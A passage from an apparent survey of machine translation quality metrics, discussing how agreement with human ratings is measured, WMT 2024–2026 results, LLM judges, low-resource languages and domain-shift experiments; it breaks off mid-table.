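At the segment level, researchers also have to decide which translations to compare with each other. They can pool all of them, or calculate the agreement separately for each source passage and then average. (They can also group by system.) The results can conflict completely, as in this invented case:

| Source | Translation | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
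| Easy | A | 90 | 0.84 |
| Easy | B | 80 | 0.86 |
| Hard | A | 50 | 0.44 |
| Hard | B | 40 | 0.46 |

The Pearson correlation over all four translations is 0.96, but for both sources the metric scores the worse translation higher. Its scores reflect only that the second source is hard to translate and that translations of it tend to be worse.

The right grouping depends on the decision. To choose between systems A and B, the hospital needs a metric that can compare two translations of the same instruction, so it should look at agreement within sources. If it has already chosen a system and wants to know which pages a nurse should check first, it has to compare translations of different sources, and a metric that identifies hard sources is of some use. Pooled agreement is then the better guide, although it won't show whether the metric identifies hard pages that have been translated well.

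Perrella and colleagues tested how much pooling rewards this sort of guessing. They built three "sentinel" metrics that lack the information needed to judge a translation properly. One receives only the source, one only the reference and one only the translation. All three use the same type of encoder as COMET and were trained on WMT ratings collected between 2017 and 2022. A source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so a fair test of whether a metric can judge translations should rank it last.

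On WMT's 2023 Chinese-to-English data, with all translations pooled, the source-only sentinel, which doesn't see the translation, was in the fourth-best group of metrics by Pearson correlation, ahead of COMET, BLEURT and a judge based on GPT-4. When agreement was calculated separately for the translations of each source, the sentinel fell to the bottom group and the GPT-4 judge rose from the seventh group to the first. The pooled ranking had favoured metrics that had learned which kinds of sentence usually get low ratings. Perrella and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gained because it hadn't been trained on WMT's ratings and so was less likely to have learned this.

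Grouping by source doesn't stop the translation-only sentinel from scoring well. In WMT's 2024 results, which used soft pairwise accuracy for systems and compared passages within each source, this sentinel averaged 0.650. CometKiwi, a reference-free version of COMET that is given the source, averaged 0.640. The sentinel can't compare a translation's meaning with the original's, but it can detect clumsy language, which may go along with mistakes of meaning. CometKiwi may still use the source, but a score of 0.640 on this test is no evidence that it does.

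The rank of a sentinel, a metric that reads only the source or only the translation, also depends on the measure of agreement. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compared four segment-level measures and found that the translation-only sentinel ranked from 6th to 16th. The source-only sentinel ranked 13th on one measure and 25th on the other three. WMT now includes sentinels among its baselines, so readers can see how much of a metric's score is attainable without reading both texts.

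### Noisy raters as a ceiling

Even a perfect metric cannot correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. Let R be the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between translations and not rater noise. R is also the correlation one would expect between two independent sets of ratings of the same translations. If a metric always returns the same score for the same text, then

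r_observed = r_true × √R

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this attenuation formula in 1904. In it, r_true is the correlation with the average rating that an unlimited number of similar raters would give.

Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.36, which is then the reliability R of a single rater's scores. A metric can be expected to correlate with either rater at no more than √0.36 = 0.6. If a metric's observed correlation is 0.45, its estimated true correlation is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. Averaging the scores of four such raters for every translation raises R to 0.69 and the ceiling to 0.83, which is why some experiments average several raters.

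The formula also helps in comparing a metric with a human rater. At WMT 2025, two people rated each translation for most language pairs, so researchers can treat one person's ratings as a metric and test them against the other's. In the example, the second rater would score 0.36 and the metric 0.45. The metric's higher score means that it follows the raters' long-run average more closely than a single rater does, provided that its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. It is still below the limit of what can be measured, which is 0.6.

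That proviso is a weakness, because a metric trained on similar raters' scores can share their leniency. Shared leniency also makes R larger, so the formula corrects for unreliable ratings but not for invalid ones.

Noise in human ratings matters less when whole systems are compared, because averaging over each system's texts removes much of it. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) estimates that the pairwise accuracy observed in practice is very close to what noise-free ratings and an unlimited test set would give. It still recommends publishing an upper bound beside the results, since a metric shouldn't be expected to reach 100% against noisy ratings.

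### Adequacy against fluency

Human scores combine at least two qualities. Adequacy is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, and fluency is how natural and grammatical it is. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, classified the errors in five sets of MQM ratings as adequacy or fluency errors and ranked the systems on each quality. For 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was better on adequacy and the other on fluency, so no single score can agree with both rankings of those pairs.

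Whether the overall human ranking follows adequacy or fluency more closely depends on the systems in the test. If the systems differ widely in adequacy but are about equally fluent, adequacy will decide most of the order, and a metric sensitive to adequacy will look best. In the five data sets, the variance of the systems' adequacy scores was on average three times that of their fluency scores. The overall human ranking agreed with the adequacy ranking on 96% of pairs and with the fluency ranking on 76%.

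Shayegh and colleagues regarded part of this imbalance as a bias and tried to reduce it by assembling artificial systems from the real ones' translations. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, take a different view. Nobody knows what a representative set of translation systems would look like, they argue, so nobody can say how much of the imbalance is bias. They also found that the artificial systems had unrealistically uniform scores, which distorts the p-values in soft pairwise accuracy. They propose treating the balance as a setting that the user chooses:

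β = Var(adequacy) / (Var(adequacy) + Var(fluency))

The variances are calculated across systems. The method reaches a chosen β by giving some real systems more weight than others, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. Using the variances in the 2025 paper, β for English-to-German is about 0.84 for 2023 and 0.69 for 2024, so the two years' tests rewarded somewhat different things.

Changing β can change which metric ranks highest. In the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, versions of xCOMET and MetricX switch places repeatedly as β varies, while in the 2024 English-to-German data their order is largely stable. Shayegh and Kazemi chose these two datasets to illustrate both outcomes, so the examples don't show how common either outcome is.

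The proposal is attractive for a hospital, which cares far more about adequacy than fluency. The paper suggests writing a few pairs of translations in which one is slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent, deciding which is preferable, and adjusting β until the test favours metrics that agree with those choices. But the same β can mean different things in different data sets, and even when β is fixed, the ranking of metrics changes with the choice of systems. If the tested systems hardly differ in fluency independently of adequacy, no reasonable weighting will show which metric judges fluency best.

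### From a correlation to a decision

Correlations are useful for some practical questions, such as how much rating work a metric can save when an evaluator combines its scores with a smaller set of human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) reports that the share saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and metric score differences, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the work.

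Choosing between two particular systems is harder, because the user has only one score gap to interpret. Mathur and colleagues compared metric scores with human ratings for 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019. BLEU's Pearson correlations with the ratings that year were above 0.8 for nearly every language pair. Yet raters found no significant difference in about a quarter of the system pairs that differed by 3 to 5 BLEU points, and they preferred one of the systems in half the pairs with no significant difference in BLEU. The newer metrics in the study made fewer such errors, but their correlations don't show how large a score gap must be to be reliable. Finding that out requires a similar count for the same metric and kind of text.

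Correlations and pairwise accuracies are not enough to show that a metric can be used with a cut-off, because adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether metrics could identify translations in which MQM raters had marked no errors, and found that the metrics often overestimated or underestimated quality.

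Agreement measures also don't reflect how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 translated instructions, ten of which contain a dangerous dose, and its nurses rate those ten lowest. A metric that gives those ten its highest scores and ranks the other 990 in the same order as the nurses has a pairwise accuracy of 98%.

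## Agreement studies across languages and genres of translation

The most direct test of a metric is to collect human ratings of real systems' output and calculate how well the metric agrees with them. These studies are observational, using whatever languages, systems and raters are available, so researchers may find that a metric does worse on one set of texts than on another without being able to say why. WMT has run the best-known series since 2008. In 2022 its organisers concluded that metrics built on neural networks were better than surface metrics and robust across subject areas. The 2024 results supported that conclusion, but the 2025 results partly contradicted it.

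### From three language pairs to sixteen

By 2024, many of the competing translation systems were general language models, newer than most of the ratings used to train the metrics. In the WMT24 results, Freitag and colleagues compared 26 metrics on news, fiction, speech transcripts and social media posts. Raters used MQM to assess translations from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Each metric's final score was the average of its soft pairwise accuracy on systems and its accuracy on passages. An ensemble called MetaMetrics came first with 0.725, just ahead of MetricX (0.721) and xCOMET (0.719). The 2022 version of COMET scored 0.688, BLEURT 0.686, chrF 0.608 and BLEU 0.589. Neural metrics beat surface metrics on all four kinds of text, and the organisers found no sign that fine-tuned metrics were less accurate on language models' translations.

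The source-only sentinel, which never receives the translation, scored 0.513. Measured from there, BLEU's lead is 0.076 and that of the best metric 0.212.

The Spanish passages contributed almost nothing to this ranking because no metric did noticeably better on them than calling every pair a tie. The source-only sentinel, which ties every pair, had an accuracy of 0.680, so the raters must have tied about 68% of the pairs. Every metric's accuracy was between 0.680 and 0.689. The Spanish systems were also close together in quality, with 12 of 15 sets of translations averaging less than one penalty point (one minor error) per passage. BLEU's soft pairwise accuracy for these systems was 0.512, below the sentinel's 0.580, while xCOMET reached 0.791.

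There was also weak evidence that fine-tuned metrics do best on languages for which they have training ratings. GEMBA-ESA, a language-model judge not trained on ratings, was in the top group of metrics for ranking the Spanish and Chinese systems but well behind xCOMET for German (0.793 against 0.905). Freitag and colleagues point out that the Spanish and Chinese pairs were new and had no ratings for fine-tuning. The lack of ratings can't have been a large disadvantage, because xCOMET scored 0.890 on the Chinese systems against GEMBA-ESA's 0.908.

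The 2025 test covered far more languages. Lavie and colleagues report results for 16 language pairs, with targets including Bhojpuri, Maasai, Serbian and Egyptian Arabic. The organisers used an automatic difficulty estimator to pick hard source texts and took output from around 20 systems per pair. The table compares the two years, averaging over the three pairs of 2024 and the 14 pairs of 2025 that had reference translations.

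| Metric | Systems, 2024 | Systems, 2025 | Passages, 2024 | Passages, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.663 | 0.770 | 0.515 | 0.543 |
| chrF | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.516 | 0.554 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.734 | 0.791 | 0.525 | 0.558 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.823 | 0.709 | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | 0.734 | 0.526 | 0.547 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | – | 0.849 | – | 0.489 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.511 | 0.509 | 0.515 | 0.193 |

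YiSi-1 compares the word vectors of the translation and the reference, much as BERTScore does. In 2024, COMET led BLEU by 0.16 at ranking systems. In 2025, BLEU led COMET by 0.06, and the reference-free CometKiwi was barely ahead of the sentinel. The organisers ran the same trained COMET and CometKiwi models in both years, but the languages, systems, texts and raters changed.

Language models prompted as judges were the best at ranking systems. GPT-4.1 reached 0.849, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 reached 0.846 and Claude 4 reached 0.833. On single passages, however, GPT-4.1 scored 0.489 and Claude 4 scored 0.352, both below the translation-only sentinel's 0.494.

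Ties probably explain part of this contrast. Most of the 2025 raters used error span annotation with its 0-to-100 scale, and the sentinel's 0.193 implies that they tied only about 19% of pairs. When GEMBA-ESA did worse against such ratings in 2024, Freitag and colleagues thought its frequent ties were the likely reason. Suppose a judge ties half of all pairs, regardless of whether the raters did, and is right about 75% of the others on which the raters had a preference. Its accuracy is

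0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.81 × 0.75 ≈ 0.40

A metric that never ties and is right about only 66% of the raters' preferences scores 0.81 × 0.66 ≈ 0.53. Tie calibration doesn't help the judge because calibration can merge different scores but can't separate equal ones. The judge's averages over a whole test seldom tie, so it can still rank systems well.

### Why the order changed

Lavie and colleagues tested two explanations for why surface metrics did so well. The first was that the result depended on how agreement was measured, but plain pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same results (0.767 for BLEU and 0.701 for COMET). The second was that some developers had tuned their translation systems to metrics such as COMET. When the systems most likely to have been tuned were excluded, COMET rose to 0.770, level with BLEU. Tuning can therefore explain why COMET fell behind BLEU, but not why it lost the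 large lead it had in 2024.

The organisers mention other possible causes. The sources were harder and longer, there were fewer passages per language pair, and translation quality varied more. The rating method also changed from MQM to error span annotation for 12 of the 14 pairs. These changes happened together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the effect.

A comparison within the 2025 data has the same difficulty. In five language pairs, raters placed the human reference alone in the top group, while in three others it ranked only in the middle. Average agreement on systems was lower in the three pairs than in the five, by 0.151 for BLEU, 0.152 for chrF and 0.043 for COMET. This would be expected if poor references distort the scores of the metrics that depend on them most. But for several small language-model judges, which don't use references, agreement was 0.16 to 0.20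 higher in the three pairs. Something else about the languages or systems must have raised the judges' agreement, and it may have affected BLEU too.

The 2024 German and Spanish tests used the same English source texts, but COMET's soft pairwise accuracy was 0.879 for German and 0.778 for Spanish. GPT-4's translations averaged 1.58 penalty points per passage in German and 0.12 in Spanish. GPT-4 may translate better into Spanish, or the four Spanish raters may have been more lenient than the ten German ones. If they were more lenient, COMET's lower agreement with them is weak evidence of how well it judges Spanish translations.

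Some of the ratings were also wrong, which the organisers recognised only later. For the speech texts, the German and Spanish raters compared translations with an automatic transcript that contained recognition errors, although the human translators had worked from correct input. One of the two German reference translations averaged 4.92 penalty points on speech but 0.80 on social media posts. A metric could therefore agree with the raters on the speech texts by penalising correct translations.

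Despite all this, the size of a meaningful COMET gap hardly changed. Freitag and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for an 80% chance that the human ratings differ significantly:

| Metric | German, 2024 | Spanish, 2024 | Chinese, 2024 | 14 pairs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| BLEU | 5.4 | 11 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The 2025 figures come from Lavie and colleagues, who used a slightly different test. The COMET thresholds are more useful than the BLEU ones because they don't have to be looked up for each language, but the 2024 estimates are based on few systems. When the organisers re-estimated the thresholds with one system left out at a time, the precision of COMET's German threshold was sometimes as low as 50%. Both teams warn against using such thresholds in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

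For the 2026 task, WMT planned 21 language pairs, including English to Kazakh, Northern Sámi and Ligurian, and stopped commissioning references written from scratch. The new references are either corrected machine translations or synthetically generated, so BLEU may now score highest whichever system's wording is closest to the machine translation that the editor corrected. The organisers dropped English to Korean because they couldn't obtain human ratings. Vietnamese is a new target language, but only from Czech, so a hospital translating from English into Vietnamese would still lack a direct comparison.

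The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) gives the subtitle of the organisers' findings as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This fits the results of Guttmann and colleagues, whose prompted open models agreed with human rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models did.

### Agreeing as well as a second rater

Guttmann and colleagues also report that, at the system level, their models agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. Results like this have led researchers to ask whether metrics have reached human parity. The answer depends partly on the rating method. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares how well language models agree with people and how well people agree with each other, for each language pair and subject area. With the WMT25 error span ratings,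 people agreed with each other significantly better than most of the models agreed with them, in the majority of pairs and subject areas. With MQM ratings, people had no such general advantage.

Agreement was low throughout. The study measures it with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and treats 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the error span results were below 0.667.

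Parity with one rater is therefore a modest achievement. In the earlier example, one rater's reliability R was 0.36, and the metric's correlation with the raters' long-run average was 0.75. The average of n raters correlates with that long-run average at

√(nR / (1 + (n − 1)R))

For R = 0.36, this is 0.73 for two raters and 0.79 for three, so the metric does better than two raters and worse than three. A team can improve its human ratings by hiring another rater, but rerunning the metric gives the same scores, including any mistakes.

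A metric can also agree well with human raters on average but miss many of the worst translations. In the 2025 task, some systems produced the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if the first rater gave it less than 10 out of 100, and tested how well the second rater and each metric identified these translations. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which are high only if most flagged translations are catastrophic and most catastrophic ones are flagged.

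| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 79 | 30 | 42 | 44 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 41 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

GPT-4.1 did better than the second rater for Icelandic, where translation into the wrong language was not the main problem, but the second rater was clearly ahead for the other three languages. The metrics' Arabic scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every translation would give an F1 of 76% if 61% of them were catastrophic. That is probably what the sentinel's 76% reflects, and COMET's 79% is hardly an improvement. These figures also overstate how well the metrics perform, since Lavie and colleagues chose each metric's cut-off to give the best F1 on the same human scores.

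*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* suggests why the language models missed such cases. They gave good scores to accurate translations in the wrong variety, even though the prompt told them to score these at zero. How serious that is depends on how the translation will be used. A publisher that has paid for Egyptian dialogue would reject a text in Modern Standard Arabic, but many Egyptian readers could still follow medical instructions written in it. A hospital would need to treat a low rating for a wrong dose very differently from one for the wrong dialect.

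### Languages with few or no ratings

Two of the 2025 language pairs, English to Italian and English to Maasai, had no references, so surface metrics couldn't score them. CometKiwi's soft pairwise accuracy averaged 0.517 over the two pairs, against 0.501 for the source-only sentinel and 0.593 for the translation-only one. GEMBA-v2, a newer version of the prompted judge, reached 0.764. The averages combine a well-resourced language with one that has very little text online, so they don't show how much of CometKiwi's weakness comes from Maasai.

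More evidence on African languages comes from AfriMTE, a collection of translations with human ratings of adequacy. In 2024, WMT participants scored 2,815 of these translations, in 13 language pairs, with their metrics. Freitag and colleagues report promising results for English to Swahili, English to Egyptian Arabic and Moroccan Arabic to French, but considerable problems for English to Luo and English to Twi. Larger models did better, as did moderate-sized models whose developers had trained the encoder further on African languages before fitting it to ratings. Metric developers need only ordinary text for this extra training, and such text is easier to find than professional raters of Twi.

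A metric can also fail on a language because of tokenisation, the step in which its encoder cuts a text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has few pieces for a script, the tokeniser splits words in that script into many short fragments. If the vocabulary lacks a character, the tokeniser may replace it with a general "unknown" marker. Two different words can then become identical, and fine-tuning on ratings cannot make the metric distinguish them. This is a particular concern for Indian languages, some of which have their own scripts. Machine Translate's list of WMT26 papers includes Salvin and Hingmire's *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, which deals with diagnosing and correcting this bias in COMET, and Mishra, Sharma and Khetarpaul's *Translation Metrics Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes*.

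Most of the world's language pairs have no human ratings. Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, tested nine evaluators without them. They used FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences that professionals have translated into some 200 languages, and paired every language with every other, which gives 41,412 translation directions. They converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and reasoned that, if the professional translations are good, a reliable reference-free evaluator should score them near 1.

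MetricX had the highest average, at only 0.623, followed by Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, at 0.616. A newer and larger version of CometKiwi than the one WMT ran as a baseline averaged 0.328, and xCOMET averaged 0.322. No evaluator was best in every direction. In 18.3% of directions, even the highest-scoring evaluator gave the professional translations an average below 0.5.

Scores were highest where an evaluator's documentation listed both languages as supported. Where it listed only one, scores tended to be higher if that was the target language. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.650 when it supported only the target language and 0.411 when it supported only the source, and all nine evaluators showed the same tendency. The comparison holds the languages constant because the two groups contain the same language pairs in opposite directions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an evaluator needs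 the target language to judge both how well a translation reads and how accurate it is.

This study's ranking of evaluators deserves little weight, because the study doesn't measure agreement and an evaluator that gave every text a 1 would rank first. The evaluators' scales also differ. A score of 0.8 from MetricX corresponds to one major MQM error, while the meaning of 0.8 from Qwen depends on how the model interprets 80 out of 100. FLORES translators worked mostly from English, so the two texts in a pair such as Luo and Thai are usually separate translations of the same English sentence and may differ slightly in meaning.

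The low scores are more informative. If a company discards translations scoring under 0.5, and its evaluator gives professional work 0.4, the company will discard good translations. The evaluator might still rank two Luo translations correctly, but only human ratings of better and worse Luo translations could show whether it does.

### Fiction and film quotations

WMT's 2024 test included fiction, and neural metrics beat surface metrics there too. But the German part of that result rests on 27 rated passages, and raters who count errors may not reward the qualities that readers look for in a story. On those passages, the raters gave GPT-4 an average of 0.69 penalty points, against 0.81 and 2.04 for the two human translations. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which expert translators clearly preferred human to machine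 translations of literary paragraphs, but standard metrics did not score the human translations higher. It also cites a review of literary translation by language models, which found that metrics based on word overlap broadly agreed with experts or readers in only one of seven studies.

Their own study uses 71 lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote as jokes. The lines came from an online poll that the researchers had no part in. In *Gentlemen of Fortune*, for example, a man playing the wolf in a children's show introduces himself with a rhymed threat. Without help, Claude Opus 5.5 translates the threat accurately into unrhymed prose and loses the joke. When told why the line is funny, it writes a rhymed translation, pairing "gruff" with "stuff".

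The researchers had several language models translate the complete subtitles into English under six conditions. In the first, the model got no help. In four others, it received descriptions of the characters, a list of the famous lines, the list with a short explanation of each joke, or the list with explanations and approved translations. In the sixth, it had to search the web for the famous lines and explain them itself. The first author, a native Russian speaker and former professional translator, then ranked the conditions for each film by how well the famous lines were translated. The table gives the rank correlation with that ranking, averaged over the five films, for translations by GPT-6 Sol.

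| Evaluator | Whole film | Famous lines only |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | −0.18 | −0.67 |
| xCOMET | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| MetricX | −0.31 | −0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge | −0.21 | 0.80 |

All three learned metrics tended to reverse the human ranking. The researchers had expected whole-film scores to miss the difference, because each film has between 8 and 23 famous lines among thousands of ordinary ones. But this can't fully explain the result, since CometKiwi and MetricX agreed with the human ranking much less when they scored only the famous lines. A bias toward literal wording would produce this pattern. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which reference-free metrics scored literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones.

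Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than the metrics on the famous lines, but the comparison wasn't fair because it also received the approved explanation and an approved translation, which the metrics did not. When it judged whole films without that material, it did no better than the metrics. Two other judge models that were given the explanation and translation averaged 0.59 and 0.72, so the extra information seems to matter more than the choice of model.

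The evidence for a true reversal is limited. With six conditions, the rank correlation for a single film must reach about 0.89 or −0.89 to be statistically significant, and results varied between films. On *The Pokrov Gates*, all three metrics' scores for the whole film correlated moderately with the human ranking. Averaged over the five films, the correlations for CometKiwi and MetricX on the famous lines are too negative to be plausibly due to chance, but the other four averages could be chance variation around zero.

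The ranking also came from one person, who had approved the explanations and reference translations used in some of the conditions. Leaving out the condition with approved translations reduces this problem, and the metrics' averages are still negative, between −0.29 and −0.54. The study is better controlled than the WMT comparisons in one respect, because within each film only the help given to the translating model changes, while the source text, model and rater stay the same. The metrics' poor agreement therefore can't come from an unfamiliar language or an unusual mix of systems, since neither differs between the translations they ranked.

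## Experiments that change the subject matter or the quality of the texts

So much changes between WMT campaigns that when a metric agrees less with raters, the cause is not obvious. Four studies have tried to isolate a cause. They either control which ratings a metric learns from, or test it on a new kind of text while keeping the other conditions as steady as their budgets allowed.

### Training on bad translations, testing on good ones

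Sellam and colleagues wanted to know how BLEURT would cope with translations better than those it had learned from. They imitated this quality drift with ratings they already had. They sorted the rated translations from WMT 2017 into ten equal bins, from the worst (B = 1) to the best (B = 10), and drew training and test examples with these probabilities:

P(train) = 1 / B^α

P(test) = 1 / (11 − B)^α

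The skew factor α sets how far the training and test sets differ. At α = 1, the training set keeps all of the worst tenth of the translations and 10% of the best tenth. At α = 3, it keeps only 0.1% of the best tenth, and about 84% of its examples come from the worst tenth. The test set is skewed equally strongly toward the best translations.

Every metric agreed less with the raters as the share of good translations in the test set grew. This included BLEU, which isn't trained on ratings, so the narrower range of quality probably explains much of the drop. Comparing the metrics with each other is more informative. Without its extra training stage on altered Wikipedia sentences, BLEURT dropped below BERTScore at a training skew of 1.0 and below sentence-level BLEU from 1.5 onwards. With that stage, it fell below both only at 3.0.

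The skewed training sets were also smaller. Of 5,344 rated translations, the sampling kept 50.7% at α = 0.5 and 11.9%, or about 640, at α = 3. Some of BLEURT's collapse may therefore come from having too few ratings, and a random sample of 640 would have been the natural control. The versions of BLEURT with and without the Wikipedia stage learned from equally small sets, so the experiment is good evidence that this stage helps when ratings are scarce or unrepresentative, but weaker evidence of how much quality drift alone harms the metric. The good translations also came from 2017 systems, and a current language model may make mistakes that no system made then.

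### Fine-tuning on news, testing on talks

*SESCORE2* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) changes the subject matter of the texts. Its metric, SEScore2, is first trained without human ratings. A program takes a sentence, finds a similar one in a large collection, and copies up to five of the differences into the original to create a faulty version. It labels each change as minor (−1) or major (−5), based mostly on the probability a multilingual language model gives the new words in that position. The metric then learns to predict the total.

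To see what human ratings add, the team fine-tuned SEScore2 on about 409,000 WMT ratings of news from 2017 to 2019. They tested the original and fine-tuned versions against MQM ratings of news and TED talks from 2021. The table gives Kendall correlations, averaged over English to German and Chinese to English.

| Metric | News | TED talks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEScore2 | 0.287 | 0.265 | −8% |
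| SEScore2, fine-tuned on news | 0.312 | 0.229 | −27% |
| COMET | 0.300 | 0.240 | −20% |
| BLEURT | 0.305 | 0.243 | −20% |
| BERTScore | 0.232 | 0.194 | −16% |
| BLEU | 0.130 | 0.103 | −21% |

Fine-tuning raised agreement on news by 8.7% and lowered it on the talks by 13.6%. Both versions were tested on the same sets, so the fine-tuning must have caused these differences. It changed the type of rating as well as the subject, because the news ratings were direct assessments and SEScore2's artificial labels imitate MQM. But if the change in rating type alone had caused the drop on the talks, agreement on news should have fallen too.

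BLEU and COMET fell by about the same proportion in the move to talks. Xu and colleagues also conclude that surface metrics are less affected by the move, because BLEU fell by only 0.027 and COMET by 0.060, but BLEU started from a much lower value.

The results also differ by language pair. For Chinese to English, COMET fell from 0.360 on news to 0.220 on talks, and BLEU fell from 0.176 to 0.092. For English to German, both rose, COMET from 0.239 to 0.259 and BLEU from 0.083 to 0.113. So talks are not always harder for a metric trained on news. Xu and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned version's results by language pair, and its loss on talks may come mostly from one pair.

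They suggest that the informal, disfluent style of talks is the cause. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, a 2026 study, has some evidence on informal style, but no human ratings. When a translation model received instructions about how to translate, a language-model judge scored its output higher, while xCOMET scored it 0.014 to 0.049 lower across five languages. The two evaluators disagreed on 21% to 50% of conversations and social media texts, but on closer to 10% of how-to guides and similar formal writing. Some translations that looked better and more informal got lower xCOMET scores. However, the reference translations were rather formal, so xCOMET may have been penalising departures from them.

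### Biomedical abstracts

Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of subject matter in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*. They collected about 25,000 MQM judgements of 21 systems' translations of biomedical research abstracts, in 11 language directions, from 46 hired linguists with experience of such texts. They also commissioned new reference translations, because non-native speakers or machines might have produced the published ones.

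A metric's correlation on these texts cannot be fairly compared with its correlation on WMT's usual ones, because the ratings are distributed differently, and that alone could change a correlation. Raters found no error in 72% of the biomedical passages, compared with 45% in WMT's 2022 data. The biomedical passages with errors averaged 7.6 penalty points, against 4.1 for WMT's. Average quality was therefore similar, at about 2.1 points per passage for the biomedical texts and 2.3 for WMT's, but the biomedical errors were concentrated in fewer passages.

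The team therefore looked at each metric's lead over surface metrics. They reasoned that surface metrics are fixed formulas with no parameters that could have adapted to news, so if their correlation changes, the test must have become easier or harder. Their baseline was the average of BLEU, chrF and TER. TER counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference. The table shows some of the results, including those for Prism, which scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it as a paraphrase of the reference.

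| Metric | WMT | Biomedical | Lead on WMT | Lead on biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of surface metrics | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| COMET, direct assessment only (2021) | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET, with MQM (2021) | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |

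The lead of the fine-tuned metrics shrank, and BLEURT's disappeared. BERTScore and Prism, which were not fitted to WMT's ratings, kept most or all of theirs. A version of COMET still had the highest correlation on the biomedical texts. The two versions of COMET also show the same pattern as SEScore2, in that the one with additional MQM training did better on WMT and worse on the abstracts.

The change in the direct-assessment COMET's lead from WMT to the biomedical texts depends on the baseline. Its lead over BLEU fell from 0.175 to 0.071, while its lead over TER grew from 0.169 to 0.184. BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213, and TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. If the new subject had only made the test easier or harder, both correlations should have moved in the same direction, so that assumption looks doubtful here.

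Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, raise the same objection after reanalyzing some of these ratings. They compared only translations of the same passage and gave metrics credit for predicting ties. From English to Russian, BLEU beat a dummy metric that predicts a tie for every pair. The margin was nearly 20 percentage points on the biomedical texts but very small on WMT's news. They think BLEU benefits from literal, formulaic writing, in which a correct translation tends to share the reference's wording. From Chinese to English, so many translations had no marked errors that no metric consistently beat the dummy. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance in the ratings rather than to the metrics, since most metrics beat a random baseline when scores were averaged over several passages.

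These are good reasons not to quote a figure for how much worse COMET performs on biomedical text, but they do not account for the drop in rank as easily. Every fine-tuned metric in the study had a lower correlation on the abstracts than on WMT, while BERTScore and both versions of Prism had higher ones. However, the language pairs, systems and raters also differed between the two data sets, and the correlations pool translations of different passages, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of subject matter either.

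BLEURT also did poorly in a much smaller study of an even less familiar subject. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with human ratings of 60 translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. BERTScore's correlation with the human ratings was 0.75 and BLEURT's was 0.32. COMET did relatively well, but its scores were only 4.8% lower for catastrophic translations of two passages, which human raters scored 56.7 points below the others. With so few texts, two bad passages can largely determine a correlation.

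### What ratings from the new subject add

The most useful result in the biomedical study comes from comparing versions of one metric on one test set, so it needs no surface baseline. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET with different numbers of biomedical judgements added to its usual training data, and averaged the results over eight training runs.

| Biomedical judgements added | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the raters' order, ignoring ties |
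|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.287 | 64.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.313 | 65.7% |
| 6,000 | 0.328 | 66.4% |

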